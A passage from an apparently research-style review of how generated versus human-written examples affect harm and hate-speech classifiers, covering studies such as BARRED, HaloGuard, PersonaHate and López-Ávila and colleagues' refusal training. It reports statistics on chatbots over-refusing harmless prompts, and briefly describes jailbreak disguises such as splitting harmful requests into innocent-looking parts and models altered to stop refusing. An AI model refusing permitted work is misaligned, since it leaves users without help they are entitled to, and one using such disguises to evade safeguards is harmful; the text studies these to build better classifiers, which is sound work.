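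New human-written tests don't necessarily isolate the effect of typicality either. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025) found one guardrail model 57.2 percentage points less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones. The public prompts may have been in the model's training data, and the new prompts also differed in style. Only 145 prompts were new, and 135 of those were harmful, so accuracy on them mostly depends on how often the model missed harm, whereas a larger share of the public prompts were harmless. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

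### An experiment that would isolate typicality

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary only who writes the training examples and how typical they are. They could train the same classifier on four sets of, say, 1,000 threats each: typical threats written by a model, edge cases a model wrote on request, typical threats written by people, and edge cases written by people. Each set would need the same harmless texts, apart from the near misses in the two edge sets. The same people should label all four sets; otherwise, a difference in label quality could be mistaken for a difference in typicality.

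The test texts should be real posts that the researchers collected independently of all four sets. One group of people would label each post under the policy, and another would rate how typical it is. The researchers could then report results separately for typical threats, atypical threats, near misses and borderline cases. The results for atypical threats would be the most informative:

| Result on real atypical threats | Most likely explanation |
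|---|---|
| Both typical sets do badly and both edge sets do well | Typical examples cause the fault, and asking a model for edge cases repairs it |
| Both typical sets do badly and only the human-written edge set does well | Typical examples cause the fault, but the model's edge cases don't repair it |
| Both generated sets do badly and both human-written sets do well | Something other than typicality is wrong with generated text |
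| All four sets do well | The classifier learned enough from its earlier training |

A fifth set, of unedited threats that the model writes without special instructions, would show whether generated examples cluster around typical cases. People could rate these for typicality alongside the real threats. A mixture of typical examples and edge cases would also be worth testing, since classifiers seem to need both.

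Borderline cases need a different kind of score because they have no agreed label. If 60% of people call a remark a threat, researchers could check whether the classifier gives it a probability near 60%. This check requires many labels per text. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which Machlovi and colleagues included in their collection, has graded severity scores and 7,912 annotators, but its 39,565 comments average only 3.4 annotations each, too few to tell an evenly disputed comment from one that most people agree about.

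Finding the atypical threats would take the most work. The researchers would need a few hundred to detect a moderate difference between classifiers. If one violent post in five is atypical, they would need about 1,500 violent posts to get 300 atypical ones. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, people would have to read about 185,000 posts to find those 1,500. A keyword search would take much less work, but it would miss the remark about the wooden house.

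## How do generated harm examples compare with human-written ones?

Researchers have compared models trained on generated toxic text with models trained on human-written text. These experiments measure how much performance drops when a language model writes the examples, though they don't isolate typicality as the four-set design would. The size of the drop depends heavily on what material the language model is given.

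### Inventing examples and rewriting them

A developer who needs examples of threats can give a language model only the category's name or definition and ask it to invent them, or give it real threats to rewrite. If 20 of 1,000 real threats are veiled, a model that rewrites all 1,000 will work from 20 veiled threats, even if mode collapse means it would almost never invent one from the name or definition alone.

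Rewriting can still go wrong. The model might turn the remark about the wooden house into "I'll burn your house down", which is a threat but a typical one, or into a sincere compliment that keeps the label "threat". Rewriting also can't supply a kind of threat that the real set lacks, or help a developer who has no real threats.

Generated text can get a lot of its variety from the prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human-written answers to general questions with language models' answers. On a scale where 100 means no shared wording, the human answers scored 89.2 and the generated ones 79.6. The difference in variety of meaning was much smaller (0.971 against 0.951, measured by the average distance between embeddings). But the questions determined most of the subject matter, and a developer who asks for a thousand threats doesn't usually supply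 a different subject for each one.

AI rewrites of real harmful posts did well in one small test. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots will translate, summarise or expand harmful material that a user gives them. Most of their material was generated, so they checked whether real posts would have given different results. They had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and OpenAI's moderation model still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful. They then gave nine chatbots both versions of each post in nine tasks.

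For every chatbot, the average number of tasks that produced a harmful response differed by less than 0.1 between originals and rewrites. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 3.27 for the originals and 3.20 for the rewrites. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences, though they don't name a statistical test. They also didn't train a classifier on either version. The moderation model selected both the original posts and the surviving rewrites, so a threat too veiled for it to detect couldn't have entered the comparison.

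### Are missing insults the problem?

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found a clearer disadvantage for generated text. They studied detoxification, in which a model rewrites a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning. To make training pairs, they altered five language models internally to prevent refusals, then had them add toxicity to neutral sentences. Some of these sentences came from ParaDetox, a human-written detoxification dataset, and others were negative film reviews.

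The same small model was trained on each generated set and on the human-written data, then tested on human-written sentences from ParaDetox. The joint score combines how well the model removes toxicity, keeps the meaning and writes fluently.

| Training data | Distinct insults in the training data | Distinct insults left after detoxification | Meaning kept | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 390 | 34 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
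| Generated from ParaDetox sentences (5 sets) | 293–367 | 36–45 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Generated from film reviews (5 sets) | 326–386 | 40–49 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.322–0.362 |

Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the generated sets produced worse models because their vocabulary of insults was narrow and repetitive. The human-written data had the most distinct insults and produced the best model, but this explanation doesn't account for the differences among the generated sets. The film-review set with the fewest insults (326) produced the best model of its group, with a joint score of 0.362. The model trained on the set with 386 insults, almost as many as the human data, scored only 0.338.

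Repetition doesn't explain the scores much better. In the set that the larger Qwen3 model wrote from ParaDetox sentences, one swear word made up 56% of all uses of the five most common insults. In the human data, the most common insult made up 42%. The smaller Llama 3 model spread its insults about as evenly as people did (41%), but its set led to a lower joint score than the Qwen3 set (0.434 against 0.455).

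The film-review sets scored lower mainly on preserving meaning. According to Pletenev and colleagues, adding toxicity to text that is already negative often distorts its meaning. The change of subject may also have lowered the scores, since none of the training sentences in these sets came from the same source as the test data.

A classifier only has to recognise toxic text, so distorted meanings might affect it less. The number of insults the model failed to remove is probably a better guide to how well a classifier would do. With three of the five sets generated from ParaDetox sentences, the model left 36 or 37 distinct insults, close to the 34 it left with human data, though it left 45 with the other two.

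The models produced all of these texts by rewriting harmless sentences, so the subjects were real but the insults had to come from the model. Rewriting toxic sentences as neutral ones seems to work better. Pletenev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models did this with real toxic sentences, and training on the resulting pairs worked about as well as training on fully human-written pairs. A developer who has some real threats might therefore do better to use those as the harmful examples and generate only the harmless counterparts.

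### When a model invents the whole training set

Much can go wrong when a model has no real text to work from, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 3,000 examples per label for ten classification tasks. None of the tasks concerned harmful text, but some, such as detecting sarcasm, depend on similarly subtle judgments. In one condition, the prompt only described what to write. In another, each prompt also included a few real examples, with instructions to imitate them without simply rewriting them.

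The researchers trained classifiers on each kind of data and tested them on real texts. These are the scores on five of the tasks for BERT, a small language model from 2018. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for all the labels.

| Task | Trained on real texts | Generated with real examples | Generated without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 91.5% | 89.3% |
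| Spam messages | 97.2% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 81.5% | 63.4% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9% | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 86.9% | 56.0% |

Generated examples worked nearly as well as real ones for sorting news but were almost useless for detecting humour. Both the loss in performance and the gap in diversity between real and generated texts tended to be larger for tasks that crowdworkers had judged more subjective. Showing the model real examples recovered much of the loss, and for irony the generated examples then worked better than real ones.

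Li and colleagues also found that, in eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on generated examples were more accurate on test items whose labels people agreed on. This fits the idea that generated examples teach clear cases better than borderline ones. But classifiers trained on real texts showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and any classifier will seem less accurate on items where people dispute the "correct" label.

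The large losses on humour and sarcasm may have another cause. When crowdworkers labelled samples from the humour task, their agreement was barely better than chance, yet the classifier trained on real texts scored 97%. It had probably learned some feature of that dataset that separates the jokes from the other texts but isn't what makes them funny. The test texts came from the same dataset, so real training data had an advantage that generated data couldn't match, however varied it was. A fairer comparison would test on real texts from a different source.

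GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and Li and colleagues warned that newer models might do better. Later studies using newer generators and actual hate speech have had more mixed results.

### Adding generated posts to real ones

Developers often have some real harmful posts and want more. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, simulated this by keeping half of the labelled training data in four hate speech datasets and replacing the other half in various ways. The table gives the average F1 score for the hateful categories, with two small language models as classifiers.

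| What fills the gap | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| The real posts that were held back | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| ToxiGAN's posts | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Real posts translated into German and back | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral's posts, written from five real examples | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Mistral's posts, written from category definitions | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano's posts, written from elaborate prompts | 42.7% | 45.6% |

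ToxiGAN's posts were about as useful as real ones, while posts generated from definitions barely helped and those from GPT-4.1 nano made results slightly worse. Real posts added only 2.4 percentage points, so there was little room for any method to fall short of them. Again, a model given real examples did better than one given only definitions, by about one percentage point.

ToxiGAN trains a small text generator for each category of hate, starting from real posts, and a second network that tries to tell real posts from generated ones. Training alternates between making the generator's posts less similar to a set of neutral texts and making them pass as real. A large language model writes only the neutral texts, not the toxic posts. The favourable result therefore applies to generators that have learned from real hate speech, whose output is closer to rewriting than to invention.

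The first of those goals may also make the generator less likely to produce veiled hate. Remarks like the one about the wooden house resemble neutral text, so a generator that learns to move away from neutral text would presumably avoid them. Li and colleagues report that ToxiGAN's posts were about as toxic as real ones, or more so, on an automated measure, but they don't report whether the posts included subtler kinds of toxicity.

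Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, found that an even simpler kind of rewriting could beat generation. They started with 1,000 real posts from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and added up to 30,000 generated ones, using four small language models in 16 setups. For comparison, they made 30,000 posts by randomly deleting, inserting or swapping words in the real ones, or by replacing words with synonyms.

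The classifier's F1 score for hate speech was 65.2% with the 1,000 real posts alone. Adding generated posts raised it to at most 70.0%, while the mechanical changes raised it to 71.4%. The best mixture of both methods reached 72.2%. In one of the two setups that scored 70.0%, annotators judged none of the sampled generated posts to be realistic, so at least some of the benefit of generated data depends little on resembling real hate speech.

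Cleaning the generated posts may have removed some of the most useful ones. Casula and Tonelli trained a classifier on the 1,000 real posts and kept a generated post only if the classifier predicted its intended label. This removes many mislabelled posts but, like Wilson's method for thinning a training set, it can also discard unusual posts with correct labels.

The mixtures ranked differently on HateCheck, a set of deliberately constructed tests. The mixture that scored best on ordinary posts did worse on HateCheck than mechanical changes alone, for all seven target groups. The mixture that did best on HateCheck had scored lowest of all 16 on ordinary posts. HateCheck scores varied a lot between repetitions, so the exact order may not mean much. Still, a developer who chose a generator by its average score on ordinary posts could easily end up with one that does badly on such tests.

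### Training on generated hate speech alone

The best evidence for generated data comes from *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o read posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for extremism, and describe the likely author of each. They combined these descriptions with general ones from a public collection and selected 2,285 characters that were as different from one another as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which the characters gave their views on 34 groups, such as Muslims, women and refugees.

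This method falls between invention and rewriting, because the characters are given real people's attitudes but not their words. GPT-4o-mini also refused far less often when asked for a character's monologue (29.5% of requests) than when asked directly for hateful text (96.2%), and the text it generated with a character was more varied.

Six automated judges labelled the monologues, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of them gave it that label. The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful. A small classifier trained on no other hate speech data averaged an F1 score of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, scored 78.6% when the researchers only prompted it to classify the texts.

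The classifier trained only on generated examples did best on HateBenchSet (88.9%), the only one of the four benchmarks that consists of generated text. On the three benchmarks of human-written posts, it averaged 73.7%, about the same as LFTW (73.8%), a classifier trained on hate speech that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it. A classifier trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets averaged 77.1%. These comparisons aren't exact, because the classifiers are built on different language models and the 13 datasets may overlap with the benchmarks. But the results show that a classifier can learn to recognise a good deal of human-written hate speech from generated examples alone.

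Zhang and colleagues also took existing models and trained them further on PersonaHate. The average score over all four benchmarks rose for every model. Separating the generated benchmark from the human-written ones gives a less even picture:

| Model | F1 on generated hate speech, before and after | Average F1 on human-written posts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4% → 86.8% | 69.6% → 71.6% |
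| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1% → 87.1% | 69.1% → 69.8% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4% → 87.8% | 73.8% → 73.8% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa (13 datasets) | 82.7% → 87.1% | 77.1% → 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.8% | 68.2% → 75.9% |

The first four were already hate speech or toxicity classifiers, and they improved mostly on generated text. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, improved just as much on human-written posts. PersonaHate therefore seems a good substitute for human-written training data when a model has had none, but seems to add much less when the model has already had plenty.

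Variety mattered more than quantity in these experiments. With 2,000 training texts about one group from one generator, the average F1 score was 64.5%. With 2,000 texts about all 34 groups from all eight generators, it was 72.6%, about the same as with 10,000 texts about five groups from one generator (72.4%). With the full set of more than 67,000 texts, it was 77.6%. These results support the claim that bunched examples hurt a classifier, at least when they bunch around one target group and one model's style, but the experiments didn't vary how blunt or veiled the texts were.

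In a test on new kinds of hate, Zhang and colleagues generated just 540 examples about six topics, including mask-wearing, vaccines and the 2021 Capitol riot, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 score on a benchmark covering those topics rose from 61.0% to 76.7%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 1% to 5% of the hateful posts on four of the topics. Generated examples can evidently fill a gap quickly once a developer has identified it.

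### Results for unusual cases

Average scores can hide poor results on veiled hate, and these studies mostly don't report the breakdowns that would reveal them. Pletenev and colleagues give overall scores for each training set, and Chu and colleagues give averages for each chatbot. The ToxiGAN paper reports results for each dataset but not for each kind of hate, although one dataset includes labels for irony and stereotypes.

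Casula and Tonelli split their results by target group, and the PersonaHate study splits them by target group and topic. These splits help check whether a classifier protects some groups less than others, but they don't measure how typical the examples are. For example, "I hate immigrants" and "I hate disabled people" have different targets but are equally blunt.

The 2023 study of ten tasks comes closest to distinguishing typical members of a category from atypical ones. It separates items that people agree about from items they dispute, but this only distinguishes clear cases from borderline ones.

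The PersonaHate study also has some evidence about disputed texts, though it concerns the labels and not the classifier. Three people checked 400 of the generated texts. All three agreed on 281, and the automated labels matched theirs on 276 of those. On the other 119, the automated labels matched the majority view on only about 72. The researchers acknowledge that implicit hate, quotation and reclaimed slurs are especially hard to label.

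PersonaHate may also contain less veiled hate than real platforms do. To find hateful authors on 4chan, the researchers kept only long posts that Google's Perspective classifier had scored highly for attacks on identity. If an author wrote only coded remarks, their posts would probably have scored too low to be included. The general characters may make up for some of this, but they produced hateful text much less often than the 4chan ones (6.8% against 21.3% in GPT-4o-mini's output).

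Some of the missing results would take little work to produce. HateCheck already labels every sentence by type, so grouping Casula and Tonelli's predictions by those labels could show whether generated posts helped with slurs, threats or quoted hate. For PersonaHate, a few people could rate a sample of the benchmark posts as explicit or implicit, and the researchers could then compare the classifier's errors on the two kinds.

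## Do language models produce edge cases when asked for them?

Most of the generated posts in those comparisons came from general requests for hateful or toxic text, and few requests asked for difficult cases. Language models do write veiled threats and harmless texts that look harmful when asked, and training on these can remove many errors. But requested edge cases are often easier than real ones, and few experiments have tested whether asking for difficult cases is what reduces the errors.

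### Four ways to ask

The invented texts in this table show what four kinds of request might add to a set of threats.

| Method | What the developer asks for | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a dimension | A threat in the form of a compliment | "Your daughter's school has such a pretty playground. No fence, either." |
| Asking for a hard case | A difficult text that isn't a threat | "Touch my fries again and you're dead," to a friend at lunch |
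| Writing a contrast pair | A threat and a harmless text that share most of their words | "I'm coming over to finish you" and "I'm coming over to finish the painting" |
| Rewriting a real text | A threatening version of "Lovely wooden house. Is it for sale?" | "Lovely wooden house. They burn so easily." |

*Naming dimensions* means listing the ways cases vary before generating any. Threats, for example, vary in how explicit they are and whether they depend on a condition. The developer (or a model) lists the possible values of each dimension and requests texts for every value. This counteracts mode collapse. In the earlier example with an exponent of 2, a thousand generated threats contained fewer than one veiled remark on average. If the developer requests equal numbers of direct statements, warnings, historical references and veiled remarks, and the model complies, a thousand threats will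 include 250 veiled ones. However, the requests won't cover kinds of threat that are missing from the list.

IBM used a simple version of this method for its harm classifiers. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, had two models write new prompts for each of XSTest's ten types of safe prompt, five at a time. The request explained the purpose and gave the example of a tennis player who wants to know how to smash a ball. This produces many near misses, but only of the ten types already in XSTest. It also makes XSTest a less independent test of the classifiers.

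The same team also generated atypical examples by having models disguise plainly harmful prompts using 24 strategies, such as splitting a request into parts that each look innocent. These disguises are jailbreaks, so a classifier trained on them probably learns more about evasion than about veiled threats.

*Asking for a hard case* lets the model determine what makes the case hard. The developer supplies the policy and a label, and asks for a text that would test a good classifier. The label "not a threat" should yield near misses, and "threat" should yield atypical threats. This method can produce kinds of hard cases that the developer hasn't listed, but the model has to predict what a classifier is likely to misclassify.

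A *contrast pair* prevents a classifier from relying on some shortcuts. Both sentences about coming over to finish something contain the same verb, so the classifier has to use what comes after it to tell them apart.

*Rewriting* here means changing a real text so that it moves from one side of a harm category's boundary to the other. Researchers call the result a counterfactual edit if the change is as small as possible. Rewriting can supply the harmful half of a pair when the developer has only harmless texts.

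### How BARRED generates hard cases

*BARRED* combines the first two methods. It needs only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, and one model, GPT-5-mini, does all of the generating and checking:

1. The model lists dimensions that could affect the label, and the system removes near-duplicates. For each dimension, the model then lists possible values with a probability for each, as in Verbalized Sampling.
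2. The system picks a dimension, one of its values and a label at random. Every value of a dimension has the same chance, so a value that the model considers rare comes up as often as a common one.
3. The model writes a text that fits the value and the label. The prompt asks for "a challenging boundary case, rather than a trivial one".
4. An "advocate" argues for the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges, one lenient and one strict, each decide on a label. If either rejects the intended label, they read the arguments and decide again.
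5. If both judges accept the intended label, the text joins the training set. Otherwise the model gets the objections and rewrites the text, keeping the same value and label. After a set number of failures, the system discards it.

Suppose the draw is "compliments about property" with the label "not a threat". The model might write "Lovely wooden house. They burn so easily, so get the wiring checked." One judge might call this fire-safety advice and the other a threat. The next version might be "Lovely wooden house. Have you had the wiring checked?" Both judges would accept this version, but it is a much easier case.

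The published examples include rewrites that improve a case and rewrites that make it easier. One policy forbids a customer-service chatbot from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. When asked for a case that obeys the rule, the model first wrote a reply listing the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected this plain violation. In the rewrite, an excellent near miss, the chatbot declines to locate the technicians but gives the coordinates of two service centres.

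For another policy, on health advice, the model described the symptoms of three kinds of eye infection and labelled the text as containing no advice. The judges disagreed in both rounds because someone might use the symptoms to decide what to do. The rewritten text drops the symptoms and only names the kinds of infection, which makes the label easier to defend but removes what made the case difficult.

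Both judges must agree, so the method filters out many cases that informed people would dispute. *BARRED* mostly uses "boundary cases" to mean near misses and atypical members. The debate would probably eliminate "Someone should teach you a lesson" under either label, and who should decide its label is a separate problem.

### Are the requested cases actually hard?

*BARRED* generated 1,000 training examples for each of four policies and used them to fine-tune small models. Each policy had two tests, one curated by humans and one generated, with labels that a person had checked. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning.

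| What the classifier checks | Human-curated test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a user has repeated a message too often | 52% → 96% | 60% → 93% |
| Whether a reply gives away an employee's location | 70% → 87% | 85% → 98% |
| Whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions | 52% → 93% | 53% → 98% |
| Whether a text contains health advice | 80% → 89% | 91% → 99% |

The training clearly works, since the small model matched or beat GPT-5-mini, which had written its training examples, on all eight tests. But none of the four policies is a typical harm category, and deciding whether a reply contains an employee's coordinates is probably easier than deciding whether a remark is a threat.

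The generated tests were easier than the human-curated ones. All ten models in the comparison did better on the generated version of both the health and privacy tests. Before training, the model was already 11 percentage points more accurate on the generated health test than on the human-curated one, and 15 points more accurate on the generated privacy test. After training, the gaps were 10 and 11 points, so they don't show that the model had learned what generated text looks like instead of the policy.

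That result casts some doubt on the method, because the generated tests came from a procedure similar to the one that asks for challenging cases. The human-curated health test was harder even though it was a sample from an existing benchmark. Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference, since a person verified every generated item. For the other two policies, neither kind of test was consistently easier. The trained model scored 3 points higher on the human-curated test for repeated messages, but that difference is small for tests with 158 and 114 items.

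*BARRED* also reports experiments that changed parts of the method. Using more values of the dimensions raised accuracy, with smaller gains each time. Removing the debate lowered accuracy from 85% to 58% on human-curated items and from 99% to 65% on generated ones. Having a single model criticise and revise its own texts instead did no better (53% and 65%). None of these experiments removed the request for a challenging case, so ordinary examples, spread over the same dimensions and checked by the same debate, might have worked just as well.

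The missing experiment would be easy to run. Someone could delete the sentences that ask for difficulty, keep the rest of the prompt, and train the same classifier on the resulting texts. They could also count how many texts fail the debate under each prompt. A model trying to write examples near the category boundary presumably writes more that fall on the wrong side, so asking for difficulty may produce more wrong labels for the debate to catch.

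*BARRED* cites an earlier paper, with which it shares an author, as evidence that boundary cases help. In *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024) used generated cases to improve the prompt that tells a model how to classify texts. In each round, a model writes difficult cases for the current prompt, a person or another model labels them, and the system uses the resulting mistakes to write a better prompt. In later rounds, the generating model also receives cases that were difficult for earlier prompts. If the current prompt leads to false alarms about workout jokes, for example, the next round can include more of them. The model therefore has some evidence of which cases are difficult and doesn't have to guess.

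Levi and colleagues tested the system on film-review tasks that included detecting spoilers and content that calls for parental guidance. It beat two other prompt-improvement methods, which used real reviews. But most of the real reviews contained no spoilers or adult content, whereas the generated set was almost evenly balanced between the two labels. The improvement could therefore come from this balance as much as from the difficulty of the generated examples. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the "correct" answers by following a long, detailed prompt, so the test measured how well each method recovered that prompt's rules.

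### Contrast pairs on a large scale

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for chatbot requests, built around near misses. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it learns from examples that models generate from written rules. Of its 1.26 million prompts, 35.0% are harmful, 17.2% are ordinary harmless requests, and 47.9% are near misses, meaning harmless prompts close to the edge of a particular rule.

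Its rules divide harmful and harmless content into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they list words that also appear in legitimate requests, and the legitimate requests most likely to cause false alarms. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and the legitimate requests include questions about fire investigation. A model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart together, imitating the style of a real prompt. For example, a request for help intimidating a witness might be paired with a question about how prosecutors prove witness intimidation.

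The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9% on seven benchmarks. The best rival, which is almost nine times as large, scored 87.0%, and the larger HaloGuard model scored about 92%. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

These results are strong, but they don't show how much the pairs contributed. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no version trained without them, and the classifier also differs from its rivals in its rules, its underlying model and the many disguised prompts in its training data. Four of the seven benchmarks come from the same sources as some of the real prompts whose style the generated prompts imitate. The developers used only the training portions of those sources, but the classifier was still trained on text similar to those benchmarks.

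Training on a large share of near misses, meaning harmless prompts near a rule's edge, doesn't guarantee few false alarms. In a multilingual evaluation, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil. Near misses made up 55.4% of its training data in those languages, the highest share for any language group. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these false alarms to thin coverage of harmful prompts and calls for cleaner near misses.

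### An experiment that adds only the pairs

The clearest evidence that contrast pairs help comes from an experiment in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026). The goal was a chatbot that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about politics. Training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse propaganda also made it refuse many factual questions.

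The researchers therefore had a model turn political prompts into pairs, each with one request that the chatbot should refuse and one on the same topic that it should answer. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks for a text condemning the force's enforcement of that policy as malicious. To vary the difficulty, the researchers asked for clear cases 40% of the time, borderline ones 40% of the time and a mixture the other 20%.

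They added nearly 5,000 of the harmless halves to the training data and tested the chatbot on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without the harmless halves | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that the chatbot refused | 32.94% (about 507) | 4.16% (about 64) |
| Harmful prompts that the chatbot refused | 91.88% (about 1,414) | 87.72% (about 1,350) |

The chatbot wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Given the earlier example with severity scores, some increase in missed harmful prompts was to be expected, because the researchers added only harmless near misses. Adding difficult harmful prompts as well might have reduced that increase.

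A shortage of harmless examples probably doesn't explain the benefit. In another comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 53.0% of the harmless halves even though the training data included 5,000 general harmless prompts. Adding the pairs' harmless halves to the training data reduced this to 4.6%. A second model's refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 28.7%.

But learning to distinguish political questions from propaganda didn't make either model less likely to refuse harmless requests on other subjects, such as killing weeds. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts both with and without the pairs, and the second model's rate rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer will therefore probably need separate pairs for each part of a policy. For example, pairs about jokes may do little to help a model handle threats quoted in a police report.

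López-Ávila and colleagues trained a chatbot to refuse, so their result may not apply to a harm classifier. The test pairs also came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would treat difficult political questions from real users.

### Who edits better, people or models?

In 2023, people were still better than models at writing counterfactual edits, which aim to reverse a post's label while changing the post as little as possible. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by three models, including the ChatGPT of the time. The researchers trained classifiers on the original posts plus one kind of edit, then tested them on posts from other datasets.

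For hate speech, human edits gave the best results, followed fairly closely by ChatGPT's. For sexism, a mixture of human and model edits did best. The models' main weakness was often failing to change the label. Two of the researchers checked 100 of ChatGPT's edits for each task and found that 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits still had the original label. The classifiers were still trained on these edits as if their labels had changed.

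ChatGPT also changed too much. By one measure, its edits for sexism changed about 12 words per post, while people's changed about 2. Deleting "female" would be enough to fix "I do not like female engineering teachers", but ChatGPT rewrote the sentence to express no preference between female and male engineering teachers. The result is easy to recognise as harmless. It teaches a classifier that polite statements of neutrality aren't sexist, which it probably didn't need to learn. Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's edits for hate speech were easier to learn than human ones, and suggest that they weren't ambiguous enough to help with unfamiliar posts.

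These results are now three years old, and newer models seem better at rewriting a text so that it crosses a category boundary. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) studied queries that people had typed into the search box of a Czech cancer centre. They wanted to recognise medical emergencies and suicidal thoughts, but they found only 28 real queries about emergencies and 2 expressing suicidal thoughts, which they saved for testing. For training, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite ordinary queries as more urgent ones on the same topic, with a similar length and style.

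A second model, which didn't know the intended grade, confirmed it for 94% of the medical rewrites and 90% of the psychological ones. For hate speech, 58% of ChatGPT's edits had succeeded. These results are only loosely comparable, because people rather than a model checked ChatGPT's edits, and urgency may be easier to change than hatefulness.

The researchers then used embeddings to build a simple detector. They subtracted the embedding of each ordinary query from that of its urgent counterpart and averaged the differences to get a single direction. A new query scores highly if its embedding points in that direction. The detector caught all 28 real emergencies, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 8. But the detector's threshold was much more cautious, and it raised false alarms about 19.5% of harmless queries, compared with none for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Still, rewrites of ordinary queries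 were enough to build a detector that recognises real emergencies. A developer who has thousands of comments about houses but no veiled threats might try the same method.

A third scale, meant to grade how sensitive a query's topic is, shows what can happen without matched pairs. The researchers couldn't change the sensitivity while keeping the topic fixed, and their detector mostly learned to separate medical questions from administrative ones, such as where to park. A threat classifier trained on threats and recipes could go wrong in a similar way.

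### Stereotypes of hard cases

When people list members of a category, they mostly name typical ones. Hard cases are also a category, so a model asked for one may produce the best-known kind. For example, if a developer asks for a harmless question about poison, the model may write one from a toxicologist preparing a safety lecture. That case is easy because the question states its protective purpose. A real dog owner is more likely to type "is antifreeze deadly" without explaining why.

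A classifier could then learn that a stated good purpose makes a request safe. It would flag the dog owner, who gives no purpose, and let through anyone who claims to be a toxicologist.

The instructions behind *HaloGuard 1.0* seem likely to produce such cases. Each harmless twin takes one of nine approaches to its topic, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones, and has the viewpoint of a scholar or someone preventing harm. The developers anticipated the problem and added the same disguises, such as role play and claims to be doing research, to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone wouldn't reveal the label. They also had the model imitate real prompts and included separate examples of violent figures of speech. These precautions make sense, but no experiment shows how well they work.

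In the two pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, a different cue separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Both harmless prompts are questions that begin with "What", and both harmful ones are commands, such as "Write a compelling argument". A chatbot could get all four right by answering questions and refusing commands. It would then wrongly refuse a harmless command ("Write a neutral summary of the refugee policy") and answer a question that asks for propaganda. Two pairs are too few to show how common this pattern is, but anyone with the full set could count how often it occurs.

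In the same project, hard cases generated on request proved easy for the model tested. The researchers had a model write 12,175 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 18 types such as figures of speech, safe targets and political metaphors. They removed 157 that a classifier labeled truly harmful and gave the rest to Qwen3-8B before its refusal training. Only 63 of the remaining 12,018 (0.5%) failed to get a helpful answer. By comparison, the same model refused 2% of XSTest's handwritten safe prompts.

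Prompts that are easy for a model can still be useful if later training makes it overcautious. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse political propaganda raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to as much as 74%. When López-Ávila and colleagues added the dangerous-sounding prompts to the training data, the rate fell sharply. Many of the 18 types match XSTest's own, so XSTest is a rather favorable test here. Stereotyped near misses can correct a crude mistake, such as treating every "kill" as violent, but they are less likely to help with the subtler mistakes that remain.

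Other studies also suggest that generated cases are easier than real ones. In Řeháček and colleagues' study of hospital queries, agreement between two open language models and oncologists ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on generated queries and from 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers used generated queries mainly to supply emergencies and suicidal statements, which are easier to grade than vague, less urgent complaints.

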